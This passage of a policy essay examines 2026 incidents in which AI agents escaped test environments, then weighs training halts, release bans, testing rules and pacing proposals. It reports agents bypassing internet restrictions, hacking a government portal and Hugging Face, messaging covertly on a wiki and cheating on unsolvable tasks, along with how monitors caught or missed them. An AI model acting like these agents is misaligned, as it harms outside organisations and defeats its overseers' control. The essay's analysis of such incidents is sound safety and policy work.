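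The agent read parts of the portal's internal files and settings and created a small test file on the server. In an email to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, OpenAI reported no sign that the agent had seen patient records or personal information. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The government still had to set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation, so taxpayers bore part of the cost.

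Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had not told the government about the breach until 10 September, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported. OpenAI's staff had recorded the incident by 12 August. In October the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary inquiry that the agency might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents in which its agents took unintended actions, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

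Some of these incidents were small. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that agents exchanged messages on a German wiki and that OpenAI did not disclose this for weeks. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that agents behaved unexpectedly on American government websites, where they seem to have obtained only public information.

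The incident of 20 September was different because it happened during training. The agent's task was to find information about a person who had written a blog post. It got around OpenAI's limits on internet access and sent questions to a public chatbot, some containing clues from the task. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* mentions no damage to anyone outside OpenAI. The setback was to the company itself, which stopped the run and decided never to resume training that model.

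### Why these are harms without a takeover

The organisations lost control of private data and credentials and had to spend time and money on repairs, much as they would have after a burglary. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a public record of AI incidents. Its *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) counts the breaches as an incident because an AI system's malfunction directly caused unauthorised access. An event can count as an incident without a permanent loss of human control or a plan by the system to gain power.

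People did not lose the ability to switch the systems off. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the main research model, although it found and shut down another version from the same family four days later. The agents at OpenAI were mostly looking for answers to their tests, and Anthropic saw no sign that its models had goals of their own.

OpenAI called the July intrusion a "warning shot" about loss of control. People who fear a takeover can reasonably cite it as evidence, but Hugging Face would have suffered the same losses even if that fear were baseless.

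### What the companies stopped

OpenAI's earliest measures matched the harm best because they applied to testing, where the damage had occurred. It disabled ExploitGym on 20 July. OpenAI said in August that, immediately after the incident, it had also paused work in its research clusters in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access.

The two-week pause in reinforcement learning applied to the stage of training where the behaviour had developed, but only for the latest models meant for release. These did not include the research model that did most of the damage. In a newsletter that week, OpenAI stressed that it had not paused all research, training or products. On 28 August, after introducing new security requirements, it restarted the largest run it had been holding back.

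| Measure | Stage it stopped | Incident at that stage |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI disables ExploitGym and shuts down the research model, July | Testing and internal use | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic stops all its cyber evaluations, 23 July | Testing | The three organisations |
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks, summer | Post-training | None directly, though the behaviour behind the Hugging Face intrusion began there |
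| OpenAI pauses training, testing and use with tools of its most capable models, September | Post-training, testing and internal use | The 20 September run |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Release | None |

Anthropic's measure included the evaluations run by outside partners such as Irregular, so it matched the harm exactly. In August the company said its safeguards made a pause like OpenAI's unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But the OECD entry, an AI-generated summary from about two weeks later, lists a temporary halt in training among the results of Anthropic's breaches. Fortune (2026) reported in September that both companies had identified their reinforcement learning environments as a source of the problem.

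OpenAI's September pause was the broadest, since a similar pause in June would have covered both the Medicare test and the training of the research model. The September pause began about five days after the incident and lasted 11 days. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, protected customers and anyone their agents might have harmed, but it could not protect outsiders while OpenAI was still testing the model.

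### What a release ban or a training halt would have prevented

A ban on release would not have prevented any of the harm in these four cases. OpenAI had no plans to release the main research model, and the GPT-5.6 Sol agents that took part in the Hugging Face intrusion were running in the company's own tests. A law that requires government approval before each release, like Senator Schiff's bill, could even increase the danger, because it gives developers a reason to do more of the testing that caused these incidents.

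For a few days, limits on released models also hindered Hugging Face's response, though they did not hold back the models that had attacked it. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the requests contained real attack commands. The staff used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead.

If all companies had stopped training on 1 July 2026, this would clearly have prevented only one of the four cases, the September one, which seems to have done no damage outside OpenAI. The Medicare breach and at least the earliest of Anthropic's incidents, in April, had already happened. OpenAI had been testing its research model since at least 26 June and could have continued testing it during the halt.

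A halt from 1 May would have achieved more. OpenAI began reinforcement learning in May or June for the research model that drove the Hugging Face intrusion, so that model would not have existed. GPT-5.6 Sol might still have misbehaved, but in July its agents mostly repeated or built on what the research model's agents had found. Opus 4.7 would still have been available for Anthropic's tests. To prevent all four incidents, a halt would have had to begin before April and last until developers had better controls on testing.

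A halt limited to pretraining would have been a poor safeguard in this case, though it might have reduced the hacking ability of future models. The research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so a limit on pretraining computation set just above the best existing models might have allowed it. Its persistence and its habit of working with other agents also came at least partly from later training.

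These cases weaken the mismatch argument's first premise, because the models harmed outsiders before their release. They don't make a training halt the obvious remedy, since most of the damage occurred after the relevant training, while companies were learning what the models could do.

### Was it only poor security?

Another view is that these were containment failures that ordinary security work can fix. Anthropic considers its own incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures. The models were doing a hacking exercise, and the company had described their environment incorrectly. Checking the connection before the tests, or watching the logs during them, might have prevented all three breaches. Anthropic believes the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the behaviour.

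Much of OpenAI's record also fits this view. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by the security research firm IANS, emphasises gaps in monitoring and governance and the warning signs that staff missed. In late May, an internal team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff investigating an alert linked it to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes signs that the company failed to act on.

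OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a later test based on ExploitGym, the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get reduced the model's tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Both findings are OpenAI's own. It had also improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident, so the monitor may do less well against a new kind of behaviour.

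Some evidence suggests that better security would not be enough. OpenAI's agents got past its barriers, whereas Anthropic had left a connection open by mistake. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the intrusion was a failure of alignment as much as of security. Its agents had a strong incentive to cheat because 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Training a model to stop when a task is impossible would address this incentive, but a strict training halt would forbid that training.

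The September incident is the best evidence against relying on containment alone, because it came after OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening its controls. Under a new rule, staff were supposed to pause any activity that set off a serious alert unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Staff stopped the run about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. The system had detected the problem, and the harm was much smaller than in July, so security had probably improved. But OpenAI had wrongly assumed in its safety case that the agent could not reach the live internet.

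The number of runs makes incidents harder to prevent. OpenAI's review of past incidents covered billions of training and test runs. If one run in a million went wrong, to take an invented figure, a billion runs would produce 1,000 incidents. Most might be trivial, but developers cannot choose which. Ordinary security is therefore likely to prevent most repeats of the 2026 incidents, but to be less reliable against models that are better than today's at getting around it.

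### Rules for testing and internal use

A government could regulate this stage directly, without stopping training or banning a release. Its rules might resemble the requirements OpenAI set for itself in August. The company now isolates its riskiest work more strictly and monitors all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra, it monitors all use that involves tools. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored work uses, which is a large burden but probably much smaller than that of stopping.

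OpenAI can relax these rules at any time. In a September letter to the company, US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) called for mandatory independent audits, as proposed in his Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. He also asked for a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment. An auditor with access to test records could check whether a developer follows its own rules, which outsiders cannot otherwise do.

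Requiring the same safeguards in tests as in public products would be a mistake. Developers switch some safeguards off to learn what a model can do, because a test reveals little if the model refuses to try. Monitoring can stay on, since it can alert staff without changing the model's answers. A sensible rule would let developers turn off refusals during tests but require isolation, monitoring and a person with authority to stop the run.

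The rules would also have to cover outside testers. Anthropic's three breaches happened in Irregular's environments, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions on the internet during a test at AISI. According to OpenAI, AISI identified a lack of explicit instructions about internet use as a possible cause. Anthropic likewise thinks that stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept its models off the internet. Clearer instructions would take almost no effort to write.

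Prompt reporting is another useful requirement. Services Australia and two of Anthropic's three victims had not noticed the intrusions, so they could not repair anything until the companies told them. OpenAI notified the agency 84 days after the Medicare breach. It gave notice of a later incident involving the New South Wales government in less than 48 hours, which Kwon attributed to real-time monitoring, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting and plans AI safety legislation in 2027. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would support a disclosure framework.

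Governments can also pause all testing for a while, as Anthropic did voluntarily in July. A pause is useful while a company repairs its test environments, but a long one would keep developers and regulators from learning what a new model can do, which they need to know before deciding whether to release it. If training continued during the pause, the untested models would become more capable.

Rules on testing work best when a few companies hold the dangerous models. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to soon have abilities comparable to those of the July agents. Anyone who downloads an open-source one can give it a difficult task and an internet connection at home, with no auditor or monitor. They may not know or care what it does to other people's systems.

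## Proposals of late 2026 to slow training while existing models stay in use

Because auditors cannot watch everyone who has downloaded a capable model, some people conclude that companies should stop training more capable ones. Many of them are not mainly worried about an AI takeover. josefely wrote *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (2026) for friends who want a slowdown for reasons such as job losses, and cites an October poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Proposals that autumn ranged from a ten-year halt built into computer chips to a six-week delay at one company, and all of them would leave existing models in use.

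### A halt built into the chips

In early October, more than two dozen researchers at American, British and Canadian institutions published a working paper on stopping the training of new frontier models for about ten years. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, an economist, a statistician and a philosopher at Berkeley who all worked on the paper, call the plan a "hardwired pause" in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, a column that Mint ran in English.

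During training, a chip repeatedly runs data through the model, measures the error, works out how each weight should change and updates it. Inference only runs data through the model. Under the plan, factories would stop making chips that can train efficiently, such as those Nvidia sells, and would make inference-only chips instead. As these replaced the older chips, less and less hardware would be able to train a frontier model.

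Holliday told Nautilus that such a chip can restrict the operations that training needs, and that it could also block any model that had not passed safety standards. Another option is to build an approved model's weights into the circuits. Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026) describes a chip of this kind from Taalas. It runs only Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, but reportedly runs it about 48 times as fast as Nvidia's GPUs do. Any change larger than a LoRA-style add-on requires a new chip. That is a serious drawback while developers replace their best models every few months, but it would matter much less during a halt. Frontier models are far larger than Llama 3.1 8B, so the speed is weak evidence of how well the method would work for them.

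Governments could enforce the plan because so few companies can make advanced chips. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, and it buys their mirrors from one German firm, Zeiss. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) adds that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and that only three companies make the fast memory they need. It concludes that nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips, because it would be too large and complex. China has come closest to making everything at home, according to Fithian, but still needs foreign parts.

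Someone might still try to train a model in secret on existing chips. Fithian estimates that training GPT-6 Astra took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. Eichengreen and his co-authors write that an evader trying to go well beyond it would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to convince the world that the chips were being used for something else. The chips also leave a long trail of sales and tax records. But the three accept that it may be impossible to detect a person training a small model on a single computer.

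Hiding a training run would become easier as training became more efficient, and how long the pause could last depends partly on this, according to the paper. The table uses invented rates of improvement to show how many chips would be needed to repeat a 100,000-chip run in the same time.

| Yearly gain in training efficiency | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 51,000 | 33,000 | 11,000 |
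| Twofold | 12,500 | 3,100 | about 100 |
| Threefold | 3,700 | 410 | 2 |

If training efficiency improved by 25% a year, inspectors would still be looking for a large data centre after a decade, but if it doubled every year, they would be looking for a room of computers. A halt would probably slow these gains because researchers could test fewer ideas on large runs, but nobody knows by how much.

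Inspectors would also have to check the older chips until the new ones replaced them. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* sets demanding conditions for being confident that a data centre is only running inference. These include proof that accounts for more than 95% of the computation and wiping the chips' memory every few minutes. Its author knew of no demonstration that met any of the conditions. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* replies that governments don't need such tools, because American and Chinese inspectors could work inside the AI companies and read their messages and work logs. This would probably catch a large violation at a known company, but it would not help find a hidden data centre.

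The column calls for the pause partly because continued training "may result in overwhelming disruptions to society and national security". It does not separate the disruption that new models would cause from what today's models could cause as more firms adopt them. For harms that don't involve a takeover, the plan's value depends mostly on how much of the disruption would come from each.

### The day after the pause begins

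If training slowed, employers could keep using existing models as before. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), a podcast transcript from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, presents this as an advantage. But employers might use those models to replace junior staff, and AI might even become cheaper because factories would be making chips designed to run existing models quickly. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a temporary pause during which companies could have to use all their computing power for inference, which would also increase the supply of AI. Most firms lag behind the frontier anyway, so the pause would do little to protect the entry-level jobs that are disappearing now.

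A fraudster could still write phishing emails with a chatbot, or with a downloaded model that no longer refuses any request. In the long run, requiring chips to run only approved models could make this harder, but only if the requirement covered ordinary computers as well as data centres, because the most common tools for sexual deepfakes run on a single graphics card. The fraudster would lose access to the abilities of the next generation of models, which could be a large loss for hacking.

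A political campaign could write new instructions for its chatbot and keep using it to talk to voters. It could also have the model draft several replies and send the most persuasive, as long as someone had already trained a model to score them. Faster chips would make drafting and scoring replies cheaper.

The pause could also make it harder to correct faults such as GPT-5's early answers to people in crisis, which OpenAI improved through more training. If the weights were built into the chip, any fix too large for an add-on file would have to wait for a new chip. The column proposes "scientific preserves" under international control, where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared work. Governments could allow safety fixes there too, although the column mentions only research.

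### How much an old model can improve

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, studied techniques applied after a model's main training, such as better prompts, access to tools and choosing the best of several answers. They converted each gain into the increase in training computation that would have had the same effect. Most gains were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

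Which of these gains would survive depends on what the halt covers.

| Way to improve an existing model | Halt on pretraining | Halt on all training | Only chips with a model built in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better prompts and tools | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| More computing power per task | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Choosing the best of several answers | Yes | Yes, with an existing scorer | Yes, if the scorer has its own chip |
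| Small add-on files such as LoRAs | Yes | No | Only if someone trains them elsewhere |
| More reinforcement learning on the whole model | Yes | No | No |

Suppose a year of normal progress is equivalent to a tenfold increase in training computation (an invented figure). A fivefold gain from better tools and prompts would then equal about eight months of progress, and a twentyfold gain about sixteen. Such gains could offset most of the effect of a one-year halt, but a much smaller share of the effect of a ten-year halt.

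The 2023 estimates may be too high for today's models, because developers now build many of these techniques into their products before release and because gains from different techniques do not simply multiply. But the techniques have also improved since 2023. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, noted that companies were turning from larger pretraining runs to "reasoning" at the time of use, while most laws on frontier AI were still written as if the scale of pretraining was what mattered. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, rates this kind of change as almost impossible to reverse.

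Existing models can also help people find better ways to train new ones, which would make hidden training easier. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers running software over every prompt and answer to detect forbidden research. Inference needs few chips, so the check would be reliable only if it covered nearly all the relevant clusters. It would also require monitoring a great many private conversations, which is a large loss of privacy to accept for protection against harms like fraud.

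### Anthropic's delay and Amodei's proposals

In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) for slowing AI training without stopping it. He gave two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and he feared a more capable version of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Within 6 to 12 months, he wrote, such a group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He also counted misuse and economic disruption among the risks of AI.

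Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for developers to learn much about aligning later ones. That argument covers only time for alignment research. The signatories of the 2023 letter also wanted time to develop laws and institutions, which could have been useful even if researchers had little to learn.

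In November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* what Anthropic would do alone. Mynavi News, a Japanese news site, describes the measures in detail. Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November but put this off until January at the earliest, a delay of six weeks or more, so that it could first strengthen its alignment work and its protection of model weights. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. For 14 days, a new frontier model may not be used to make later models more capable, but staff can still use it for safety and security research if they have judged it safe for internal use.

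Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial". It is modest by one measure, since at AISI's February estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time, six weeks of progress lengthens the hacking tasks that models can complete by about 23%. The delay would keep that increase from the public for six weeks only if Anthropic also released the model six weeks later, and it would not delay other companies' models.

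Anthropic told investors in an October filing that it would delay pretraining by more than a month. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check either the original date or the new one. It accepts that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in such a filing has legal consequences. It also points out that Anthropic released new models in September and early November.

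The same newsletter reports that Anthropic is holding back the general release of some newer models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Mynavi News does not mention this in its account of the measures, so the claim needs confirmation. If true, the hold would do more to prevent fraud and hacking than the delay to pretraining would, because it applies to models that already exist.

Amodei also wants Congress to pass a law with five main parts, and Mynavi News summarises them:

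- Developers would have to assess risks before training, internal use and release, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test and audit models, and the authorities could block release, internal use or training if the risk to society was unacceptable.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies.
- Developers would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, and the authorities could extend the wait.
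- The authorities could block training or deployment if a model's safeguards were not good enough for its abilities.

These powers would let a government choose the stage at which to act, an advantage over both a training halt and a release ban. A government could block the release of a model that was good at hacking while letting the developer improve its safeguards. The law would do much less about jobs. Without a much broader definition of risk, an authority could hardly call a model an unacceptable risk because firms might use it to hire fewer graduates. Amodei would leave states free to go further in most areas and would keep companies liable when they are careless, and both could matter more for ordinary harms.

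Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, doubts that tests and audits would force companies to change anything. He also argues that safeguards solve most problems with today's models in practice, except their economic and social effects. If he is right, the remaining harms are those for which a pause in training is hardest to justify, unless the next models make them much worse.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

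A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to keep building more capable AI but limit how far it can exceed human abilities. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the limit would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. For the first threshold, the test would mainly be whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

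OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one half in one place and one eighth in another, the geometric mean is one quarter and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. OpenAI has promised to publish its own figures over time.

Perplexity is a poor measure of the harms in question. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. It probably also would not have captured the effect of the post-training that made GPT-4o more persuasive in March 2025. OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, which could cover some of these gaps.

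The two plans differ mainly in who decides. Amodei wants a law, whereas OpenAI wants the companies to agree on standards. According to Diario TI, Altman and Brockman do not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They do describe the problem an agreement would have to solve. They say OpenAI's September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and the company could not know whether its rivals were taking similar care.

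### Acting before a dangerous model exists

A release restriction depends on the developer keeping the model to itself. *The Closing Window* rates developing a catastrophically dangerous model, not only releasing it, as almost impossible to reverse. Once the weights exist, thieves can copy them, the model may act outside its developer's control, or the developer may release it after all.

Theft becomes more likely the longer a company keeps a valuable model. A hypothetical 10% chance of theft each year would become a 27% chance over three years. Anthropic delayed pretraining partly to strengthen its protection against theft, so it evidently thinks the risk is serious. A thief would not need to train anything and could run the model on comparatively few chips. A training halt cannot protect existing models, such as Astra, but it does prevent more dangerous ones from being created and then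 stolen.

The July attack on Hugging Face showed that agents can escape a test environment before anyone plans to release the model behind them. If a more capable model copied its weights to outside computers, nobody could be sure of deleting every copy. Those copies could do great damage through hacking even if the model was not trying to gain lasting power.

Competition makes restraint after training harder. A developer that has already spent heavily on a model loses customers, investors and researchers while it waits, as 80,000 Hours explains. In 2025 OpenAI changed its safety rules to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Developers do sometimes hold back despite this pressure. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public for months, though both companies released a similar or better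 model soon afterwards.

*AI breakout time* gives another reason to stop early. Each new model, even one used only by its developer's staff, helps researchers build the next one faster. If a halt begins when models are close to a dangerous ability, a country that breaks the agreement needs less time to reach that ability.

These arguments are strong for hacking, where one stolen model could do a lot of damage. They are weak for entry-level jobs, because firms are unlikely to replace staff with a stolen model, and for sexual deepfakes, because suitable models are already public.

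### China, lost benefits and the advantage to incumbents

Amodei calls a stop "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the technology's benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not. Mowshowitz thinks the objection about China applies to a pause by one country, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support one that included everybody.

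The hardwired pause assumes that the United States and China both want to stop and that each can verify the other has stopped. Fithian thinks that China has less AI hardware than OpenAI alone, which would make large-scale cheating difficult. Eichengreen and his co-authors accept that either government might lose patience, but they argue that a country that cheats risks losing the benefits of cooperation for years, and that monitoring would make cheating easier to detect.

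If the United States alone slowed down, it might lose less of its lead over China than people expect. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. They learn from American models' answers, from methods Americans publish and from ways of using chips efficiently that Americans have already proven. If American companies held each model for six more months before release, Chinese companies would start learning from it six months later, and the gap might hardly change.

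Limits on American computing power would reduce the American lead. Because each advance needs many times more computing power than the last, a developer's setback would be proportionally smaller than its cut in computing power. If every advance needed ten times as much, a developer that gave up half its computing power would fall behind by about 0.3 of an advance. These estimates apply to slowdowns and longer waits before release, not to a halt of several years, during which Chinese developers could catch up by their own efforts.

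The objection that a halt would forgo AI's benefits is harder to answer. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. That forecast is very uncertain, but a ten-year halt would forgo substantial benefits even if the effect were much smaller. Existing models could still help researchers, and the proposed preserves could allow some new training for medicine. It is less clear that these could replace general progress, because the same improvements in reasoning might help with both drug design and hacking. Someone worried about job losses or deepfakes would be giving up these benefits for fairly little protection.

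A halt would also favour the companies that already have the best models. Eichengreen and his co-authors warn that frontier developers "could become privileged monopolists" unless governments regulate them. A new company could not train a better model, and chips with one developer's model built in would tie their buyers to that model for years. Governments would probably need to control prices or require developers to license their models.

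Sceptics already doubted Anthropic's motives in June, when it called for a coordinated slowdown. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported that they saw a business strategy, because the company had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) also noted the timing. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the November announcement, according to Tech Trenches, though index funds had to buy the stock that day, which may explain some of the rise. A company can profit from a measure that also reduces harm. Its motives therefore don't settle whether a slowdown is a good idea, but they are a good reason not to let the company decide by itself when the slowdown ends.
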